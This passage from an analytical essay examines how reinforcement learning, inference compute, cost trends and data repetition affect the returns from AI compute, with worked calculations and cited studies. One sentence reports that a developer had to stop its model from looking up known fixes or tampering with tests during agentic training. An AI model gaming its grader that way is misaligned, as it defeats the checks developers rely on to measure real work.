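Here R₀ is the score before RL, C is the RL compute and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises. In one set of experiments, the best recipe had a B of about 2. With that value, a model makes 20 percent of the possible gain by half of C_mid, 80 percent by twice C_mid and 94 percent by four times C_mid.

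The curve distinguishes two kinds of improvement that an efficiency multiplier does not. If a method halves C_mid, it reaches every score with half the compute, so its multiplier is 2. Raising A makes it possible to reach scores that the old method couldn't reach with any amount of compute, and no finite multiplier describes that gain.

Khatri and colleagues found that changes to training can affect both how fast a model improves and how high its performance can go. When they used a setup that left chips idle for less time, the model approached nearly the same ceiling faster. When they calculated the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them produce slightly different probabilities for the same token, and higher precision reduces this mismatch. This partly supports You Yang's idea of spending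 compute on precision, though the higher precision made little difference to the same model once the rest of the training recipe was better.

Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the highest performance it could reach. A developer who compared the two settings in a short run would have wrongly chosen the lower limit.

A better base model also raised the ceiling. A mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters needed only a sixth as much RL compute to overtake a model with 8 billion. Pretraining and RL therefore depend on each other, and a rate for RL alone means little unless we know the base model.

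In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and accurately predicted the score at 100,000. This was only a twofold extrapolation, on problems much like those in training. The ceiling applies to one model trained repeatedly on the same set of problems, so it isn't a limit on RL in general. Any such curve also has to flatten eventually, because no model can get more than 100 percent of the answers right.

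Microsoft AI reports a different pattern for MAI-Thinking-1, whose scores rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training time over thousands of steps. The model had seen no examples of long reasoning before RL began, and by the end it scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The two results are compatible, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis. Microsoft AI also had more than 5 million problems, about 100 times as many as Khatri and colleagues, which may have delayed the flattening.

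Part of the steady rise came from better base models and changes to the training method, so the straight line doesn't measure the return on compute alone. During training, Microsoft AI raised the maximum length of an attempt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so later steps used more compute than earlier ones. It also moved to newer base models, and carried over what the old model had learned by training the new one on about a million of the old model's successful solutions.

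In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive both shapes from a simplified mathematical model in which RL changes how likely a language model is to use each way of solving a problem. When they used fitted curves to predict results later in training, the accuracy of the predictions depended on the training problems and the subject tested.

Work on games also shows regular trends with exceptions. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks from scratch on a shooting game and a survival game for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, so the researchers treated each pair of trained agents as opponents and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale,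 an agent with ten times the compute gets the better score about four times out of five.

The rule held up to 100 times the compute of the smaller experiments. But in the survival game, the best network size fell over part of the range as compute grew, and Zheng and colleagues argue that no scaling law will hold for every RL environment. Developers pretrain models with one objective on broadly similar text, whereas each RL task has its own objective, so a curve measured on maths problems may not predict the return from training on software or scientific research.

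### Large gains from a small share of compute

The clearest sign that RL changed the conversion rate comes from comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 in the AECI figures that oaoage reproduces. The gap is nearly the same on Epoch AI's own index, where *GPT-4o (May 2024)* lists a score of 128 and o3 scores 147.

More pretraining produced a smaller gain. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only ten points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The largest increase came with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

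*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. That is probably right, but the scores can't show how much. The models came out eleven months apart, so OpenAI had time to improve its other post-training. o3 also reasons at length before answering, which uses more inference compute. RL made that reasoning productive, but a comparison of training compute alone leaves out the extra inference compute.

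OpenAI hasn't said how much compute the RL took. The best public figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues report that its RL took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of the compute used to pretrain it. They also say that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. So for the first reasoning models, a few percent more compute brought a gain that would have required many times more compute through pretraining alone.

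Ivanov looked for the same effect across his 19 open-weight reasoning models, which date from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted

ECI = constant + b × loss + 6.9 × years

where b is the effect of the base model's loss. Among models whose base models predict text equally well, capability therefore rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvement at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast as the frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

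Not all of the 52 percent can be credited to RL. The 6.9 points include everything that raises scores without lowering the loss, such as longer answers, better fine-tuning examples and training on the output of stronger models, which developers of open models can often do. As Ivanov says, the result also may not apply to the leading closed models. But every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the jump that came with the first reasoning models can't explain the trend. The combination of methods responsible continued to raise scores for a year and a half.

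Across the industry, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason at length. The 6-point figure may understate what pretraining could have done, because companies now put less effort into non-reasoning models. It is also uncertain exactly when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, while METR's time horizons began growing faster in October 2024. Because there are so few leading models, either date could easily be off by several months.

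### Ord's estimate of how poorly RL scales

Ord accepts that RL brought impressive gains but thinks they took little compute only because developers started from almost none. His main evidence, in an analysis from October 2025, is a pair of charts that OpenAI released with o1. They plot the model's AIME score against RL compute and inference compute, each on a logarithmic axis. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent.

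At that slope, getting from 20 to 80 percent by RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so ten times the RL compute helps about as much as three times the inference compute. The ratio is almost the same if we measure progress by the log-odds of a correct answer, so using percentages doesn't explain it. A later OpenAI chart for o3 fits the estimate, with the score on a version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude of RL compute.

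He then extends the comparison to pretraining. Other researchers have estimated that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in training compute, roughly one GPT generation, takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

This was affordable while RL was a tiny part of the total. The effect of a tenfold increase on a company's training bill depends on where it starts:

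| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |

The model might improve by the same amount in every row, but the last row takes far more compute. On this view, RL briefly gave developers a large improvement per unit of compute, and that return was bound to fall as RL's share of the compute budget grew. Ord thought xAI had reached the last row with Grok 4 and that other leading companies were close behind.

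The cost argument is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute, but the slope is less certain. Ord read it from OpenAI's charts of results on a single mathematics contest, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the first pair. As a further check, he notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. This supports his ratio only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did. The inference of a millionfold increase is weaker still, because it multiplies several rough ratios.

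The estimate also describes the RL methods of 2024 and early 2025. Khatri and colleagues found that changing the training recipe could make RL more efficient and raise the maximum performance it can reach. A company would then gain more from each tenfold increase in compute than OpenAI's old charts imply.

Finally, the comparison with inference often makes RL look worse than it is for a company, because a developer pays for RL once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Tripling the cost of every answer could easily be more expensive than increasing RL tenfold, at least in the first two rows of the table.

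### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

RL could raise scores by teaching a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or by making it more likely to produce solutions that it could already produce occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to tell these apart by giving base models many attempts and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

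For a problem that a model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The ranking of two models can reverse when each gets more attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 5 percent of attempts and the second in 1 percent. After RL, the model solves the first in 90 percent of attempts but never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 3 percent and the RL model 45 percent. With 256 attempts, if a single success counts as solving the problem, the base model averages 96 percent and the RL model 50 percent.

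Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models from several families, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote.

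Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school maths problems. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid solution. Guessing also hardly ever works in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concluded that the RL methods of the time made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. It also found that a model could learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one through distillation.

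If this is right, it helps resolve the puzzle about information. Picking the best of ten approaches a model already knows takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so even a weak signal is enough. Learning an approach the model has never used would take far more information. RL could then need very little compute at first, and much more once it had made good use of what pretraining supplied. This also fits Pachocki's view that later training mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

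Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model had solution strategies the base model lacked, and that its results rivalled those of larger models on some benchmarks. If so, the models Yue and colleagues tested may have had too little RL, or too narrow a set of problems.

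Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same models. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion on 48,000 maths problems, then gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. In mathematics, reinforcement learning usually raised the success rate on the first attempt but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts.

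Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems in the training data also changed whether RL widened or narrowed the range of programming-contest problems that the Qwen model could solve. The answer to Yue and colleagues' question therefore depends on the base model, the test and the training data. RL is most likely to widen the range where the base model seldom succeeds.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how the models solved 240 questions, using 16 solutions per question from each model. The Qwen model used 2.66 distinct approaches per question after RL, down from 3.24. But 12.7 percent of its solutions after RL took an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 RL solutions used a faster binary search.

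This doesn't prove that RL invented a new approach. If the base model used an approach 5 percent of the time, a sample of 16 solutions would not include it in 44 percent of cases. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, making rare but valid approaches more common can widen the range of solvable problems without adding any new approaches.

With enough attempts, the distinction between creating an ability and making an existing one more reliable disappears. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write any proof. A model that would find a solution once in 10^20 attempts doesn't have the ability to find it in any useful sense, and RL that raised the chance to one in ten would have created that ability for all practical purposes. In a long task made of many small decisions, modest improvements to each decision could together produce a change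 that large. Tests of up to about a thousand attempts on short problems can't detect this effect.

The distinction matters less for the conversion rate than for how far RL can go. In the invented example, the base model needs on average 20 attempts to solve the first problem, plus some way to recognise the right answer, while the RL model needs about 1.1. Using the ability therefore takes many times less compute after RL, wherever the ability came from. But if RL can only draw out what pretraining supplies, developers will need better base models to keep improving their systems.

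RL isn't limited in principle to what a model has copied from people, since AlphaGo Zero learned superhuman Go without any human games. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the training sequence used for language models to chess, pretraining models on human games and then using RL. Even with RL, more pretraining kept improving the results when the models had many attempts. This suggests that pretraining still matters for breadth, though chess has far fewer possible moves than language has possible sentences.

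### Was the gain a one-off?

RL compute can outgrow the rest of the training budget only while its share is small. At the pace Epoch AI cited in 2025, RL compute could grow by three orders of magnitude a year, while total training compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. If capability rises with the logarithm of RL compute, the yearly gain from adding RL compute should fall to about a quarter of what it was once RL is a large, constant share of the total.

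If Ord was right about when companies would reach that point, the fall should have begun by 2026, but the ECI frontier has stayed on its trend. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining sped up at the same time, so the steady trend doesn't show that RL kept its early pace, and how much RL contributes on its own remains an open question. Ord's gloomier conclusion, that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, relied partly on his belief that pretraining had stalled, which the recent drop in loss has made outdated.

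The separate speed-ups that nostalgebraist describes at OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have lasted, though the data are sparse. A single jump would have raised each company's scores without changing its later pace. Ivanov's open-weight models also kept improving at a fixed loss. These trends are hard to explain if all of RL's benefit came at the start. Companies may instead have kept increasing RL compute from a low level or kept improving their methods, but the published data can't separate these two causes.

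The very high return of 2024 and 2025, when a few percent more compute produced a generation's worth of progress on reasoning benchmarks, was therefore probably a one-off. Later returns may still be good, but they depend increasingly on better training recipes, better base models and a supply of suitable tasks.

### What longer tasks cost to train on

As models succeed at longer tasks, RL takes more compute per reward, because a model has to finish an attempt before it can be rewarded for the result. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such an attempt takes about a million output tokens. At that length, even a perfectly chosen task yields at most one bit of information per million tokens.

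Consider a group of 128 attempts by a model with 35 billion active parameters, the size of Microsoft's:

8 × 35 billion parameters × 128 million tokens ≈ 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP

In reinforcement learning, a group of 128 attempts at a single task, each a million tokens long, takes somewhat more compute than Microsoft AI used for a full pretraining update on 134 million tokens of text. That compute yields 128 verdicts, one per attempt. With attempts of 8,000 tokens, the same group would take 1/125 as much compute. The real difference is larger, because this calculation ignores the extra attention computation that very long texts require.

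Long attempts also take time. A model that writes 100 tokens per second needs almost three hours to write a million, and other chips may update its parameters many times before it finishes. Learning from out-of-date attempts can make training unstable, so Microsoft AI discards any that are more than 40 updates old. It also lowered the learning rate when it allowed longer attempts.

Credit for success becomes harder to assign when a task takes many steps. In Microsoft's agentic training, the model edits files and runs commands over many steps, and every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. One bad edit near the end can make an otherwise excellent attempt fail, and the update then discourages all the good work before it.

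Developers also need tasks that a program can grade reliably. An unreliable reward is worse than a weak one because the model learns the wrong thing from it. Microsoft AI began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and found about 4.87 million that merged cleanly into their projects, came with tests and were linked to a description of the problem. Only 265,617 remained after it built a working environment for each and checked that the tests were reliable. It then had to stop the model from looking up the original fix online, finding it in the project's history or tampering with the tests.

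Longer attempts could use up much of the growth in compute. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, they will grow 3.3-fold a year. Tokens per attempt would grow at the same rate if they rise in proportion and a developer always trains at the limit of what its model can do. With a model of constant size and 5-fold annual growth in RL compute, the number of attempts could then grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

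Developers can avoid some of this if skills learned on short problems carry over to long ones. Microsoft AI found that including maths and science problems in its agentic training made the training more stable and improved the model's software engineering and use of tools. Training on the agentic tasks neither helped nor harmed its performance on short maths and science problems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, Qwen and Gemma models trained on the same maths problems, and their performance moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Developers therefore can't count on problems that need little compute to teach skills that would otherwise need a lot.

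## Compute spent when the model answers

A trained model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter, whether the question is easy or hard. To put more compute into a hard question, it has to process more tokens. The most direct way is to reason at length before answering. Every step the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can work out an intermediate result, build on it, and return to an earlier step if it finds an inconsistency. Models learn to do this well mainly through reinforcement learning.

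A developer can also run the model many times on one question and select an answer by running each solution against a set of tests, taking the most common answer, or having a second model grade the attempts. In a 2024 study cited in METR's (2026) review of ways to score AI agents, Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude, and the share of problems that the model solved at least once kept rising. But when no program could check the answers, voting and grading stopped helping much after several hundred attempts.

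Even with a reliable check, extra tries bring diminishing returns. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system, solved almost no problems on the first try, more than 15 percent with 1,000 tries, and more than 30 percent with a million.

In a team of agents, one copy of the model divides up a project, others work on the parts, and another may check the results. A team can finish sooner than a single agent, and each member has less text to keep track of. But a team doesn't use less compute per token. Ten agents that each process a million tokens use about as much compute as one agent that processes ten million, plus the compute needed to read each other's messages.

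### Where the curve flattens

Scores often rise by about the same number of points each time inference compute grows tenfold, forming a straight line on a logarithmic axis. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how far this trend continues. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than usual. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

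| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
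| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench scores barely changed. TerminalBench scores rose little, but only because the budget grew by a third, and all six models were still improving on that benchmark at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test had only 12 problems, each worth about 8 points.

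These gains are also somewhat overstated, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. In half the runs, the models received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct, which a user with an unsolved problem usually can't provide. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, where McFadyen works, offers an explanation for the steady rise. It found that, across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a benchmark has as many tasks that take people 10 to 100 minutes as tasks that take 1 to 10 minutes, and so on upward. Each tenfold increase in the token budget then brings another equal group of tasks within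 reach, so the score rises by the same amount each time. The score flattens when the benchmark runs out of tasks or the model can't do the remaining ones at any budget. The steady rise therefore depends partly on how the benchmark's designers chose the tasks.

The returns look better when measured by time horizon. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the 80 percent time horizon sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models also benefit more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, and only sometimes use fewer tokens on the tasks they solve.

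### Training more or thinking longer

Within limits, a model trained with less compute can match one trained with more by generating more tokens when it answers. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70 percent with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The article reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14. Villalobos and Atkinson earlier estimated that reducing training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to keep the same performance.

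Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many answers people will want. Suppose two models give equally good answers. The larger has 300 billion active parameters, took 10^26 FLOP to train and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. The smaller has 100 billion, took 10^25 FLOP and writes 14,000 tokens. Each answer then takes:

larger model: 2 × 300 billion × 1,000 = 6 × 10^14 FLOP

smaller model: 2 × 100 billion × 14,000 = 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP

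The smaller model takes 9 × 10^25 fewer FLOP to train but 2.2 × 10^15 more per answer, so the two models have used the same total compute after about 41 billion answers.

| Answers over the model's life | Total for the larger model (FLOP) | Total for the smaller model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 41 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 1 trillion | 7.0 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^27 |

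A service that gives 3 billion answers a day would pass the break-even point in two weeks, and after that the larger training run saves compute overall. For a single proof, the smaller model is the better choice. Even if it wrote a trillion tokens in search of the proof, that would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/450 of the extra training compute. However, the flattening curves show that the smaller model often can't make use of that many tokens. The calculation also leaves out the compute for reading each question and the chip time lost when generating text.

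Allowing repeated attempts changes the best size for a model. A model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one. If the large model answers a question correctly half the time, the small one needs to be right in only 6.7 percent of its attempts to have the same chance of at least one success in ten.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built this into DeepMind's scaling law by adding a term for the number of attempts, k:

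loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

They minimised loss under separate limits on training compute (6 × N × D) and inference compute (2 × N × k). After fitting the formula to 106 small models, they concluded that the best model is much smaller, and trained on far more tokens per parameter, than DeepMind's rule recommends. They then trained models of this kind, which did better than those that followed the rule. However, none of the 106 models had more than 901 million parameters, and the method assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the attempts. Companies have moved in the same direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by 42 percent a year relative to the size DeepMind's rule recommends for their training compute.

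### Which compute the rate counts

In the worked example, the smaller model matches the larger one with a tenth of the training compute. By the usual definition, its efficiency multiplier is 10, although its training methods may be no better and each of its answers takes almost five times as much compute. If we count all compute over each model's life, the smaller model is about eight times as efficient as the larger one after a billion answers, and about a quarter as efficient after a trillion.

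Anyone reporting a conversion rate therefore has to say whether it counts training compute alone or inference compute as well. They should also give the compute allowed per answer if it counts only training, or the volume of use if it counts both. Few published estimates include either figure. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on three benchmarks, reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. That figure combines the effect of RL training with the effect of letting the models write more.

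Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call improvements that don't come from a better base model "non-model gains". These include gains from inference compute, the software around a model, and access to restricted assets. Each can raise a measured score while training compute stays the same, so each can look like a better training method.

Holding the compute per answer fixed solves part of the problem, but METR points out that a low limit misses what a model can do with more compute. Another method is to compare how much compute two models need to reach the same score. This fails when the older model levels off below that score, as happens with the ceilings in RL.

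### Ord's case that longer answers drove progress

Toby Ord, who also argued that RL scales poorly, thinks most of the gains in reasoning models come from using more compute at inference. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the previous version of Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had built it from. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, fitted a line, and used it to estimate what the model would have scored with answers as short as the older model's.

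On hard competition maths problems, the newer model scored 34 points higher than the old one. With answers of the old length, it scored only 6 points higher. The other 28 points, or 82 percent of the gain, came with answers up to 30 times as long. Longer answers accounted for 63 percent of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92 percent on a mock version of the AIME. Epoch AI had earlier divided the credit about equally between longer answers and other improvements, but it had not fully adjusted for the newer model writing twice as much as the old one even with its reasoning switched off.

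The percentages depend on which of the two changes Ord adds first. He starts with RL at the old answer length and credits the rest of the gain to longer answers. If he could have lengthened the older model's answers first, the extra length might have helped very little, because that model hadn't learned to use so many tokens. RL would then have received most of the credit. The analysis also covers just one pair of models. But whichever change gets the credit, users who want the full gain have to pay for the longer answers every time.

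Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) extended the argument to METR's time horizons. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50 percent time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for the task. From a METR chart of performance against spending, he estimated that Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 where its performance levelled off. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending. He was cautious about the OpenAI figures because METR had apparently estimated them from the prices of o1, an older and expensive model.

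### Costs compared with human labour

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that a rising cost per task can mean two things. Greenblatt reserves "inference scaling" for spending more on a task relative to what a person would charge for it. If an agent moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and its cost per task also rises tenfold, it is as competitive with a person as before, and the same kind of progress can continue. If its cost for the same one-hour task rises tenfold, the gain can be repeated only until the agent costs more than a person.

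Greenblatt illustrated this with invented data, and Redwood Research then analysed METR's real runs. Redwood estimated the cost of each successful run from its token count and divided that by the human cost of the task. For tasks close to a model's 50 percent time horizon, recent models cost roughly 3 percent as much as a person, and this share had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Redwood then counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of human labour. Since 2024, the time horizon had doubled about every three months with no cost limit, and almost as fast with a limit of 1/32 of the human cost.

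The 3 percent figure excludes failed runs. At the 50 percent horizon, a model fails once for every success on average. If failures cost the same as successes, including them doubles the cost per success to 6 percent, and if they cost ten times as much, it rises to 33 percent. The successful runs may also have been on unusually cheap tasks. When Redwood included failures, the costs of o1 and o3 rose noticeably, but there was still no upward trend.

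The two analyses do conflict on whether the hourly cost is rising, and Redwood's is more convincing. Ord took the budget per task that a model needs to reach a given horizon and divided it by that horizon, but most tasks use much less than the budget. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks typically cost $1.29. Reaching a horizon of that length took a limit of more than $10, because a few expensive successes on much longer tasks pulled the average up. Redwood estimates that Ord's method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. Cunningham (2026) also observes in *Expenditure on Agents* that when agents can do a task, they can usually do it for less than a person would cost.

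The two results are otherwise compatible. Ord's October result concerns questions of fixed length. A reasoning model wrote up to 30 times as much on them as before, which was inference scaling even in Greenblatt's sense. Redwood's result concerns agents that took on longer tasks afterwards. Greenblatt himself thinks that some advances, such as the gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost.

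Progress can be affordable and still require much more inference compute. AISI found that the frontier trend in cybersecurity was about 60 percent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Redwood's limits hardly slowed the trend because they were set as fractions of what a human would cost for the same task, so they rose with the task's length. AISI's limits were the same for every task and therefore cut off the longest ones first. Some of the growth in time horizons per unit of training compute therefore comes from spending more on inference for longer tasks.

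### The falling price of a fixed score

Even if a new ability is expensive at first, it may not stay that way. Gundlach and colleagues measured the decline for *The Price of Progress*, first published in November 2025. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. This gave the price of running a whole benchmark, which is a better measure than the price of a token because newer models write more. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

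log(price) = constant + b × log-odds of a correct answer + c × years

where c is the yearly change in price for a given score. The main results use only best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year.

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All best-value models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
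| Open-weight best-value models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| The same, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The second row is meant to remove the effect of competition. Any company can offer an open-weight model, so its price should already be close to the cost of running it. The third row takes out a 30 percent yearly fall in the cost of computing, which leaves a gain of about 3-fold a year from smaller models, better training and more efficient software.

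That figure depends heavily on the choice of models. With all open-weight models included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues defend counting only the best-value models by arguing that sensible buyers choose those. But a model gets into their sample by being cheaper or better than earlier ones, so some of the measured improvement comes from how the models were selected. For software engineering they had only 13 best-value prices, too few to rule out that prices hadn't fallen.

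Estimates from 2026 are similar or higher. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, puts the fall in cost at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, which made the result about three times cheaper despite a higher price per token. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis index and found a median fall of 73-fold a year. As with MIRI's estimate of training efficiency, a few extreme cases have a large effect. Weighting the scores by statistical precision gives 32,000-fold, but leaving out one score, whose trend starts with the very expensive o1, reduces that to 27-fold.

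The March 2026 version of *The Price of Progress* finds that running the record-setting model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Among best-value models, holding price constant removes about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but less than a fifth of the progress on the mock AIME and on software engineering. Ord's concern therefore applies much more to GPQA Diamond than to the other two.

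Newer models may use compute more efficiently. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, achieves similar performance with 26 percent fewer steps on average. But the largest jobs keep growing. AISI describes a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software, work that would take an engineer weeks. At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, one attempt would cost up to $2,000, compared with $9,600 for two weeks of an engineer's time at $120 an hour.

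## Training on text that models write

The scaling laws for pretraining assume that a developer can always get more text. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a developer following DeepMind's rule needs about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by only 3 percent a year.

Under the corrected DeepMind formula, a shortage of text lowers the return on compute. At 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the best model has 780 billion parameters, trains on 12.8 trillion tokens and has a reducible loss of 0.069. With unlimited text, each further tenfold increase in compute removes 34 percent of the remaining reducible loss. If the developer has no more text and can only make the model larger, the next three tenfold increases remove 28, 18 and 10 percent. Even an infinitely large model would still have about half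 of the original reducible loss. A developer in this position can train on the same text again or have models write more.

### Repeating the same text

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models in 2023 to find out how much repetition helps. One model with 8.7 billion parameters trained once on 178 billion tokens. Another of the same size went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher. They summarised their results in a formula:

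effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. For 100 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed (billions) | Equivalent in fresh tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 |
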